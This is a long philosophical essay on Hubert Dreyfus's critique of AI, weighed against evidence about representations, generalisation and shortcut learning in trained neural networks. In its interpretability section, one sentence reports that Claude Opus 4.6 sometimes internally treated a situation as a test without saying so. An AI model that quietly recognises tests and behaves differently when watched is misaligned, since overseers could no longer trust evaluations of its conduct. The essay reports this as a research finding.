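The distinction creates a difficulty for Wheeler too. He looks for mechanisms whose structure mirrors the structure of experience, so he places representations in breakdowns but not in smooth coping. If experience doesn't reveal mechanism, it gives no reason to expect the two structures to match. In the reaching experiment, something very like a representation appeared in a movement that had become smooth again. Experience may still be a fair source of guesses about mechanism, as long as someone tests them.

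Dreyfus partly accepted the need for a mechanism. He admitted that his description of experience seemed to require the brain to be what Dennett mockingly calls "wonder tissue", and he turned to Freeman to show that it needn't be. But this makes his case depend on neuroscience, and Freeman's evidence doesn't rule out representations.

### Ratcliffe's doubt

Some Heideggerians would say that looking for mechanisms was a mistake from the start. Matthew Ratcliffe argues that there can be no cognitive science of Dasein, the human kind of being. As Wheeler reports the argument, science deals with things stripped of their everyday significance, and a scientist can encounter them that way only because she already has a sense of belonging to a world. Cognitive science presupposes this sense of belonging, so it can't explain it. Andrea Rehberg makes a related objection. She argues that science turns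 whatever it studies into an object, and that the more thoroughly it does this to human beings, the more of their way of being it misses.

Wheeler replies that scientists can investigate what causes the sense of belonging without claiming that the causes are all there is to say about it. He adds that Heidegger regarded even the most basic conditions of human understanding as historical, so scientific discoveries could change our account of them. *A dilemma for Heideggerian cognitive science* presents a difficulty for this kind of position. If subjectivity depends on physical processes but isn't reducible to them, that dependence seems to need an explanation.

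Ratcliffe's argument doesn't rule out the science he doubts. An eye surgeon relies on her eyesight to study eyes, and she can still explain how they work. He has a better case if he means that a full list of causes wouldn't tell us what it is to belong to a world. That is a version of the constitutive claim, and it gives no reason to expect a machine built with the help of cognitive science to fail at anything.

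### Acting on what is absent

In 1994 Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio gave a reason to think that some tasks need representations. They noticed that critics of representation had chosen examples in which the agent responds to something in front of it, such as a wall, a can or a ball. They called two other kinds of problem "representation-hungry". The first involves things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, as when someone plans next year's holiday or asks what would have happened if the bridge had been closed. The second requires treating things alike that have little in common physically, as when someone rescuing all the valuables from a burning house has to pick out a ring, a painting and a bundle of letters.

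Critics reply that dealing with an absent object doesn't always require an inner stand-in for it. Past experience with an object can dispose an agent to act correctly now, as the rabbit's training does, and people often rely on things that are present, such as lists and maps. This is a good reason not to assume that every case of memory involves a stored description, but the reply is less convincing when the right action depends on details that change from one occasion to the next.

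Real ants are a good example, despite Dreyfus's comparison. A desert ant searches for food along a winding path, then runs home in a nearly straight line, which requires it to add up the distance and direction of every stage of the journey. If it went 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, home would be √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west. When researchers pick up an ant at the food and put it down somewhere else, it runs in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from the food, then searches for its nest there.

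In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf let ants walk 10 metres to food and then lengthened the ants' legs with stilts made of pig bristles. On the way back, the ants went about 15 metres before they started to look for the nest. Ants with shortened legs started looking after less than 6. So the ant has an inner state that represents the distance to the nest in steps, and the researchers made it wrong by changing the length of those steps. Training can't account for this state, because it was new on each journey. It is also almost exactly what Wheeler describes, a representation that is partial, egocentric and useful only for getting home.

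Rats seem to use representations of more than one possible future. Certain neurons in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in a particular place, so researchers can work out its position from their activity. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded such neurons in rats that had paused at a fork in a maze. The activity ran ahead of the animal, first along one branch and then along the other. It concerned places where the rat wasn't, though this doesn't prove that the rat was comparing the two routes.

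Dreyfus's claim is therefore too strong, even for animals whose coping he thought we share. The more modest claim survives, since the fielder, Herbert and the triangle-seeking robot do without a detailed model, and the ant needs only a distance and a direction. How much an agent has to represent depends on how much of what matters to it is out of reach. A language model receives only tokens, but the text is about hammers, bank balances and snakes, so almost everything is out of its reach. Clark and Toribio's argument suggests that the network would have inner states that stand for such things, while their critics could expect well-tuned responses to the words to be enough.

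## Representations inside trained networks

Researchers can examine a trained network much more easily than a brain, because they can record every number it computes, change any of them and run it again. This lets them test whether a network that predicts well has internal states that stand for things, or only well-tuned responses to its input. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus considered an early case in 1988, when the available networks were tiny.

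### Hinton's family trees

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped revive neural networks in the 1980s, trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Its input was a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and its output was the name or names that fitted. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not show anyone's nationality or generation. After training, some hidden units responded to nationality and others to generation.

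Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought Hinton's result proved little. He had picked a subject that people organise by generation and nationality, and even there the units matched these categories only roughly, because other features also affected how active they were. A symbol in a symbolic program, by contrast, is either present or absent. Most of the units, they wrote, "cannot be interpreted semantically at all". They added that from some random starting weights the network seemed to learn its associations without any obvious use of the everyday categories. They also pointed out, as evidence against fixed meanings, that one more training example can change what a unit detects.

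These are fair points about single units, but a network might represent something with a pattern across many units, just as a photograph can depict a hammer though no single pixel does. The brothers were aware of this possibility. In an endnote they describe the view that a network stores only connection strengths that let it re-create patterns, not copies of the patterns, and they call this a "new notion of representation". They denied that a network needs a theory of its subject, which leaves open whether it has representations.

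### What counts as a representation

According to Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, mainstream theories hold that a pattern of activity represents something only if it carries information about that thing, influences what the system does in a way that suits the task, and can be wrong. The first condition is easy to meet and isn't enough by itself. If block letters are thrown into a pond, someone with a sensitive enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word, because it does nothing with the information.

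Some philosophers set further conditions for representation. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) also consider whether a system's states take part in recognisable reasoning, whether their structure mirrors that of what they represent, and whether something like natural selection produced them. They argue that language models meet all of these conditions, with training as the selection process. The first three conditions are the most useful here because experiments can test them and they match the definition of representation that cognitivists and their critics dispute.

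### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between two of their own, and every move must flip at least one disc. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the next square in games recorded as lists of squares, such as F5, D6, C3. The 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves. The researchers never gave the network the board, the rules or the fact that C4 is next to B4.

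On games outside the training data, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Li and colleagues also trained a network on data that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and so a quarter of all possible games. It still made an illegal prediction only 0.02 percent of the time, so it can't have been repeating memorised games.

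The network might have been keeping track of the board, or it might have learned a huge number of habits about which squares tend to follow which. Li and colleagues first looked for information about the board, using a method called probing:

1. Feed games to the network and record the 512 numbers it computes at a particular layer after each move.
2. Work out, with an ordinary program, whether each square was black, white or empty at that point.
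3. Train a small second network, the probe, to predict the state of a square from the 512 numbers alone.
4. Test the probe on positions it wasn't trained on.

The best probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of the time, while always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47 percent of the time. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that if the 512 numbers preserve the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could work out the board from the list even if the network never does. To control for this possibility, Li and colleagues trained probes of the same kind on a network with random weights, which also preserves some information about the moves. These probes were wrong about 26 percent of the time, so training had evidently made the board much easier to read from the numbers.

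This meets only the condition that the pond meets. To find out whether the network uses the information, the researchers changed it. Suppose the probe reads square E6 as white and they want it to read black. They calculate how a small change in each of the 512 numbers would affect the gap *L* between the probe's answer and "black", and then move all the numbers in the direction that reduces the gap:

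*x*(new) = *x*(old) − *α* × ∂*L*/∂*x*

Here *x* is one of the numbers and *α* sets the step size. The calculation is like the one in training, except that it changes the activity while the weights stay fixed. The network then continues from the altered numbers. Li and colleagues had to repeat the change at each later layer, because those layers drew on the earlier moves again and partly restored the original E6.

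When "E6" was changed in this way, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, which should not have happened if it relied only on habits about sequences of moves. Li and colleagues tried this on 1,000 positions that can occur in a game and 1,000 that can't, and counted the legal moves the network missed and the illegal ones it included. It made an average of 0.12 errors per position on the possible boards and 0.06 on the impossible ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 when its predictions without the intervention were judged against the altered boards. The impossible boards are the better evidence, because no sequence of moves leads to them, so the network can't have learned a response to them.

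The network's state therefore carries information about the board and guides its predictions. The state can also misrepresent the game, as it does after the intervention, and the network's moves then go wrong accordingly, much as the ants on stilts ran too far. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on the game and matched their inner states to the board with up to 99 percent accuracy, so the result doesn't depend on a peculiarity of one network.

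Simple "linear" probes, which can only multiply the numbers by fixed weights and add them up, failed in the first study, with error rates above 20 percent. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), traced the failure to the labels the probes were trained to predict. The network encodes discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1, and a linear probe can't multiply *m* by *t*. Linear probes worked when the researchers trained them to predict "mine" and "yours" instead, and adding or subtracting a fixed list of numbers was enough to control the network's moves. These representations are close to the ones Agre wrote into Pengi by hand, which also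 picked things out by their relation to the player, but the network acquired them through training.

### Good predictions without a coherent model

Othello is a favourable case. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can predict legal moves almost perfectly without keeping track of anything. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a program that picked columns at random would suggest a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

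They proposed a harder test. If two different sequences of moves lead to the same position, a system that tracks the position should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should allow different continuations, though the difference may appear only many moves later.

Researchers trained transformers to predict the next turn in driving directions for Manhattan, using routes generated between the start and end points of real taxi rides. The network trained on shortest routes nearly always chose a turn that existed, and it found the shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of places. A probe of its internal state identified the current intersection 91 percent of the time. But when two routes led to the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the network passed a test of treating them alike only about 10 percent of the time. The street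 maps the researchers reconstructed from the networks' routes also contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

The incoherence also affected the driving. Replacing 1 percent of the network's turns with other legal turns, as a closed road might, cut the share of valid routes from 99 to 69 percent, and replacing 10 percent cut it to 8 percent. This fits Wheeler's view that representations help people most when smooth activity breaks down, since the network drove well until its turns were changed and then had no usable map to rely on.

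The network may still have had representations, just as a tourist with a muddled idea of Manhattan still represents Manhattan. The experiment shows that neither good predictions nor a successful probe is evidence of a *coherent* representation, which is what people usually mean when they say a network has a model of the world.

The training data made a large difference. A network trained on random routes still produced valid ones 97 percent of the time when half its turns were replaced, although it treated routes to the same place alike only half the time. The study also tested two of Li and colleagues' Othello networks. The one trained on random games passed the same-position test 98 percent of the time and almost always kept making legal moves after unexpected ones. The one trained on championship games never passed the test and soon made illegal moves. One likely reason is that experts'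 games cover only a small part of the possible games, so a network can predict them fairly well without tracking the whole board. The championship network also had far fewer games to learn from.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network could get from Kepler to Newton. Kepler could predict where the planets would be, and Newton explained their orbits with a law that also applies to other problems. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect (an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then gave it some further training to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's law says that

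*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ ÷ *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all of them were nonsense. One made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a single mass and left out distance altogether.

The test was somewhat harsh, because a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so a network trained on positions has little chance of working out *m*₂. But the network also failed to learn that force falls with the square of the distance, which it could have done.

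The same study is less favourable to the Othello networks than the earlier one. The researchers tested networks on small new tasks that depended only on the board, and checked whether the networks gave the same answer for different games that had reached the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello did no better than one starting from random weights (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect). Networks tended to treat boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, and so recovered "enough of" the board to choose a move. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who showed that their network used its representation of the board for the task it had trained on. But that representation seems to be tied to the task, as Wheeler said action-oriented representations are, and so unsuited to use as a general-purpose model.

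### Inside language models

The same contrast appears in language models, which deal with many more subjects than Othello. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues allowed exactly the same arrangements, it judged further clues consistently across the two sets only 21 percent of the time.

There is also good evidence that language models use representations. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, whose work Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, found that linear probes could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activity of a model trained only on text. Probing shows only that the information is present, but interventions can test whether the model uses it. Millière and Buckner describe a method in which researchers run a model on "The capital of France is" and save its activity, then run it on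 "The capital of Germany is" and replace one part of its activity with the saved version. If the model now answers "Paris", that part carries information about the country and helps to produce the answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced longer chains of steps. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, activity for "Texas" appeared before it answered "Austin". The researchers replaced that activity with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". When the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", activity for "rabbit" appeared before it began the second line. Suppressing that activity made the model end the line with a different word. The activity stood for a word the model hadn't yet written, so the model was acting on something absent, which Clark and Toribio thought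 would call for a representation.

More recent work bears on the Dreyfus brothers' complaint about units without meanings. In 2023 an OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7 percent of the neurons, or individual units, in a language model. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons packs unrelated features into the same neurons. Nick Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this explanation was mostly mistaken. He estimates that about 90 percent of the neurons in a 2025 model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Many apparently unrelated jobs turn out to be offshoots of the main one. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and his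 figure depends on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. If he is roughly right, the brothers' description fitted the networks of 1988 better than it fits current ones.

Other researchers translate a model's activity into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one copy of a model to turn a list of numbers recording the model's activity into a description, and another copy to turn the description back into numbers. Training rewarded only the recovery of the original numbers, but the descriptions also became more informative. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activity indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without saying so. A second technique, the Jacobian lens, estimates which concepts a model represents partway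 through its calculation. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports an improved version that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

A plausible translation may still be wrong. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the field with a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found activity related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for thousands of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, and even some causal methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The best protection is to try the method on such a network too, as Li and colleagues did with their probes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their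 main cases with independent methods.

Interpretability researchers have also become less ambitious. Over the year to December 2026, Anthropic's team moved away from its long-term aim of explaining networks completely by breaking them down into components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) explained that safety work needs interpretability now. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch fewer faults by reading their output, and researchers increasingly have to find out why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

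Dreyfus could take some encouragement from this, since finding a network's basic elements and the rules for combining them resembles the project he thought was hopeless for common sense. But Lindsey's reasons concern urgency, so the change is little evidence that the project can't succeed. The translations don't replace the project, because another network produces them and nobody learns the rules it uses. Still, they would be impossible if a model's activity contained nothing that words could describe.

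### What this means for Dreyfus and for cognitivism

Trained networks seem to pose a problem for either Dreyfus or the cognitivists. If they do well by using representations, representation was not the dead end Dreyfus took it to be, and if they do well without them, cognitivists were wrong to think that intelligent behaviour requires them.

The experiments are a bigger problem for Dreyfus. The Othello network trained on random games plainly has representations and succeeds. The taxi network trained on shortest routes came closest to succeeding without an internal model, but its success was fragile. Networks with more coherent internal states tended to handle unexpected situations better, although the taxi network trained on random routes handled them well with a map that was still quite incoherent.

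Dreyfus's main argument against representations also doesn't apply to these representations. He thought that something would have to select the relevant one, which would start the regress again. The Othello network computes the state of E6 from the moves so far, and later layers use it through the same multiplications they perform in every position, so no separate process has to search stored facts for the one about E6. The argument doesn't apply to Franceschini's robot for the same reason, but the robot had only a few things to respond to, and a language model has a great many.

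The success of these networks doesn't vindicate Newell and Simon, however. For them, a symbol's form has no connection with its meaning, which is why Q47 could replace HAMMER in the toy program. In a network, the pattern for "hammer" resembles the pattern for "mallet", which helps the network treat the two alike. Replacing the pattern with an arbitrary one would remove that help. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick's experiments, which Goldstein and Levinstein use to support the condition about structure, suggest the same about colours. After seeing a few examples that paired shades of red with the numbers computers use for them, GPT-3 could name blues from their numbers.

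Patel and Pavlick found something similar with directions. They prompted GPT-3 with grids of zeros containing a single 1, giving examples only of positions to the north or east, and it could then label positions to the south and west.

Knowledge in a language model also behaves differently from a stored expression. A symbolic program that contained MOTHER-OF (A, B) could use it to answer questions about either A or B. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time.

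Trained networks therefore have representations, but not the kind the cognitivists of the 1970s had in mind. These representations come in degrees, are spread across many units and often suit one task better than others, and the network re-creates them whenever an input requires them. Haugeland's wide definition of cognitivism can accommodate them, but it then loses the rules and symbols that made symbolic AI a definite research programme. The Dreyfus brothers' 1988 position can accommodate them too. Networks don't support Hubert's later claim that skilled coping involves no representations of any sort, but that claim was about people, and how a network predicts moves is weak evidence about a carpenter's brain.

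None of this settles the constitutive claim. Whether a text-trained model's states refer to Texas itself is a separate question about language, and even in Othello a representation can involve very little. SHRDLU's tag for owned blocks had no consequences in its world, whereas the Othello network's representation of a disc as "mine" helps to determine which moves are legal. But the network was trained only to predict legal moves, and it would predict a losing move as readily as a winning one. Its representation of whose disc is on E6 can be right or wrong even though the network has no use for the disc.

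## Generalisation and the human sense of similarity

A network that represents an Othello board correctly still has to deal with games that were not in its training data. The Dreyfus brothers' main argument against neural networks concerns this step. Network builders agree that a good network must generalise, which means giving new inputs the same output as training inputs of the same type. In 1988, Dreyfus and Dreyfus asked what counts as the same type.

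Examples alone can't settle this. Suppose someone asks how the sequence 1, 2, 4 continues. Most people say 8, because each number is twice the one before. But 7 also fits, because the gaps between the numbers might grow by one each time. In fact any number fits. The formula

*a*(*n*) = 2^(*n* − 1) + *k*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)

produces 1, 2, 4 whatever value we choose for *k*, because the last part is zero when *n* is 1, 2 or 3. Its fourth number is 8 + 6*k*, which is 8 if *k* is 0, 7 if *k* is −1/6 and 20 if *k* is 2. More examples rule out some formulas but never leave only one. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 looks safe, but it also counts the most pieces we can cut a disc into by joining one, two, three, four and five points on its edge with straight lines. With six points the answer is 31.

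When a network gives an unexpected answer, then, we can say either that it failed to generalise or that it was using a different definition of the type all along. The brothers thought that people agree on 8 because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable, which comes from having similar brains, needs and upbringings. They held, for example, that our bodies lead us to see an object and its mirror image as similar. We would call a system stupid if it treated mirror images as different but grouped together everything with some red on it, even if its rule fit its training examples perfectly. Our sense of similarity also depends on what we are doing. Children learning to read, for instance, must learn that b and d are different letters, although they are mirror images.

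Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus saw two ways to make a network generalise as humans do. Its designer could restrict it in advance to an acceptable family of rules, so that a modest number of examples would pick out one of them. But the network would then be using the designer's intelligence, and couldn't adapt to a context the designer hadn't foreseen. Otherwise, the network would have to resemble us. In 1992, they wrote that it would need the size, architecture and initial connections of the human brain, as well as human socialisation. In 1988, they had also listed needs, emotions and a humanlike body.

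Engineers do build in some of our sense of similarity. Many image networks respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears in a picture. Engineers also often add mirror-image copies of the training photographs, which trains the network to classify a dog the same way whether it faces left or right. But these restrictions still allow a vast number of rules, so they can't be the whole reason a network finds a good one.

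### The network that learned the weather

The brothers illustrated the problem with a story. The US Army wanted a network to find tanks hidden among trees, so researchers trained it on photographs of the same wood with and without tanks. The network did well, even on pictures held back from training, but it failed completely on a new set of photographs. Eventually someone noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the ones without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

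In their article, the brothers called this a "legend". Hubert's introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) tells the story in almost the same words but omits that warning. The incident probably never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected dozens of versions and found that they differ on nearly everything, including whose tanks they were and whether the network had picked up on clouds, the time of day or how the film was developed. None of them leads back to an original report. Jeff Kaufman also looked for the source, and in *Detecting Tanks* he ruled out a promising collection of military images because it was newer than the brothers' article.

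The story may have started with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013 he recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that could detect tanks in pictures. He had suggested to the speaker that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Laveen Kanal and a colleague were working on tank recognition at about that time, and Kanal later wrote that their method worked well enough for the Army to classify the reports. Their processing also removed differences in overall brightness between photographs, so if Fredkin was talking about their system, he was probably wrong.

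The legend shows how a network could go wrong, but it isn't evidence that networks often do. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* cites a more typical case from 2011, in which a program recognised cars with 57 percent accuracy in one collection of photographs and 36 percent in another. The drop is serious, but the program had learned something about cars.

### Shortcuts

Robert Geirhos and colleagues named this kind of failure "shortcut learning" in 2020. A shortcut is a rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that a shortcut is more than memorisation, because it picks up a real regularity. But that regularity doesn't extend as far as people want it to.

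In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34 percent of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent from the other. When the network compared a random patient with pneumonia to a random patient without it, it ranked the one with pneumonia higher 93 percent of the time on new X-rays from the same two systems and 82 percent of the time on X-rays from a third, where guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers also found that a network could identify the hospital system from the X-ray more than 99.9 percent of the time, so it could use the hospital system to improve its pneumonia predictions without learning anything about lungs.

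Geirhos had earlier compared networks with people. His team made pictures that combined the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When the answer was one of the two, people went by the shape 96 percent of the time and a standard network did so 22 percent of the time. The network sorted pictures mostly by texture, much like the strange system that the brothers imagined. But in 2023 Google researchers reported that a much larger network, trained on billions of pictures, went by the shape 87 percent of the time, though they hadn't built in a preference for shape.

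Language models use shortcuts too. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues tested networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The networks tended to say yes whenever the two sentences shared the same words, so they accepted that "the doctor paid the actor" follows from "the doctor was paid by the actor". *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a test of newer models, including OpenAI's o3, on puzzles about how one grid of colours turns into another. The researchers asked for the rule as well as the answer. Some models matched people's accuracy when they received the puzzles as text, but their rules relied on surface features more often than people's did. A test has to ask for the rule to detect this, because a solver can produce the right grid with either kind of rule.

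Shortcuts are also hard to remove. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that in image networks they are spread through all the layers, with early layers mostly picking up the misleading feature and later layers mostly losing the useful one. But a shortcut doesn't always cause mistakes. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) gives a simple mathematical case in which the same learned shortcut leads to failure on some kinds of new data but not on others.

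### Patterns that people can't see

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify a picture. The altered pictures are called adversarial examples. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a quick way to make them. An attacker calculates how the network's error *E* would change with each number *x* in the picture, and moves every number slightly in the direction that makes the error larger:

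*x*(new) = *x*(old) + *ε* × sign(∂*E*/∂*x*)

Here sign is +1 or −1, and *ε* is the size of the change. In the paper's best-known example, a network was 58 percent confident that a picture showed a panda. After a change with *ε* = 0.007, which people can't see, it was 99 percent confident that the picture showed a gibbon. A modest colour picture contains about 150,000 numbers, so if changing each one raises the score for "gibbon" by only 0.0001, the total rise is 15.

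Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that adversarial examples often exploit real patterns in the data. They altered a picture of, say, a dog until a network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this for a whole training set, choosing the new labels at random, so that nearly all of the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10 percent. The patterns, though invisible to people, must therefore be real signs of cats and dogs in photographs. This strongly supports the Dreyfus brothers' remark that an unexpected answer may reveal a different definition of the type. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) notes that such features make shortcuts difficult to diagnose, since nobody looking at the pictures would suspect them.

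Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus expected a machine with its own sense of similarity to seem merely stupid, and thought that networks unlike our brains generally wouldn't make exciting new generalisations. This was too pessimistic. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most of the proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. People have no everyday sense of which chains of amino acids fold alike, and whether a prediction is right depends on chemistry. The Dreyfuses' argument applies best to tasks where human judgment sets the standard, such as naming pictures or answering questions.

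### Networks that agree only on the training data

In their 1992 article, the Dreyfus brothers also worried that neural networks might be unreliable. A network has so many adjustable weights that even tens of thousands of examples don't determine their values. Two networks could therefore agree on every training case but differ completely on new ones, because of accidental differences such as their random starting weights. If no two networks generalised alike, we would have little reason to trust any of them.

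Machine learning researchers now call this underspecification, and *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that it is pervasive. For example, in 2020 McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of the same language network on the same sentence task, varying only the random choices in training. All scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard test. But on questions that depended on who did what to whom, such as whether "the lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "the doctor visited the lawyer", their scores ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

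More training examples help with an unseen case if they bear on it. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes networks that learned to apply pairs of logical operations to numbers, with one pair left out of the training data. The networks scored 88 to 94 percent on the familiar pairs, whichever pair was missing, and 28 to 73 percent on the missing pair. Of the four pairs studied closely, the hardest began with an operation that discards part of the number, so several inputs give the same result, and the other examples left more possibilities open for that pair.

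Large networks do generalise, although the brothers' premise alone would suggest that they should hardly do so. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels on 50,000 pictures with random ones and found that a network could learn them all. A network this flexible could fit the correct labels in countless ways that would fail on new pictures. Yet when the researchers trained it on the correct labels, it classified more than 85 percent of new pictures correctly. Making a network bigger often improves its performance on new cases, even after it is big enough to memorise the training data.

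No complete explanation has won general acceptance, but part of the answer seems to be that training favours simple rules. One proposed reason is that many more settings of the weights produce simple behaviour than complicated behaviour, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple rule. A network that learned 1, 2, 4 would then be more likely to double the numbers than to use a formula with an odd value of *k*. This gives a network something like the shared sense of what is simple that the brothers thought only a humanlike brain and upbringing could provide. It isn't quite our sense, however, because the average brightness of a photograph is much simpler to detect than a tank. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* cites work that traces shortcuts to this preference for simplicity.

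### Whether different networks converge

In his 1992 introduction, to which Stuart contributed heavily, Dreyfus also asks whether networks with different starting weights would develop the same internal features. This replaced the brothers' 1988 argument about the effect of one more training example. Dreyfus concedes in a note that the earlier argument begged the question, since a network that had already found the right features wouldn't need correcting. His answer to the new question is "No such invariances have been found." The main evidence was NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to read English text aloud. Researchers compared versions with different starting weights and found no consistent features.

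Later networks, however, often develop similar features even when they start with different weights, according to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026). In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a stronger claim, the "Platonic representation hypothesis". They proposed that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even if some train on pictures and others on text, because they all come to model the same world.

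One test in Huh's study directly measures which things a network treats as similar. It uses about 1,000 captioned photographs. For each one, it finds the 10 others whose images an image network represents most similarly and the 10 others whose captions a language model represents most similarly, then measures how much the two lists overlap. Unrelated networks would overlap by about 1 percent by chance. The overlap rose with the language model's ability and reached about 16 percent, which is far above chance, though most of the items on the two lists still differed.

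*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging towards. However, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a network's size alone raises its scores on similarity measures. After they corrected for this, convergence in the overall arrangement of the representations largely disappeared, but networks still increasingly agreed about which items are close neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the wider agreement, so it is still unclear whether the overall arrangements converge. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that some of the agreement may come from correlations that the networks share by accident,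 and that we can't identify what a representation is about without looking at what the system does with it.

The agreement about neighbours is enough to count against the brothers' claim, because it concerns what a network treats as the same type. But networks can agree with one another without agreeing with people. In 2022, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues tested how well networks matched people, using sets of three pictures from which people had chosen the odd one out. Guessing would match the human choice a third of the time, and the best possible score was about 67 percent, because people differ among themselves. Most of the networks matched people less than half the time. The score depended heavily on what a network had trained on and hardly at all on its size.

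### Learning from rewards

Dreyfus thought reinforcement learning was more promising than learning from labelled examples. He argued that when a person supplies the right answers, the person also supplies the intelligence, and the network can't detect when what it has learned no longer applies. If conditions change drastically, as they did in the 1973 oil crisis, even the trainer may not know the right answers. A system that learns from rewards needs only feedback from the world, which changes when the world does. He thought people acquire most of their skills in much the same way. His best example was Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which played hundreds of thousands of games against itself and became as good as a strong tournament player.

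Dreyfus saw two obstacles for reinforcement learning. The program has to deal with situations it has never met, which brings back the problem of generalisation, and "No one has any idea" how to solve that. It also has to learn which features of a situation matter. He had made the same point about horse racing. A baseball manager's statistics may favour a substitute batter in day games and count against him with left-handed pitchers, but they don't show which fact matters today. A program could record how features matter in combination, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. With 30 yes-or-no features there are 435 pairs, 4,060 sets of three and more than a billion combinations in all. Dreyfus concluded that reinforcement learning was "a small step in the right direction" and that substantial progress was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future.

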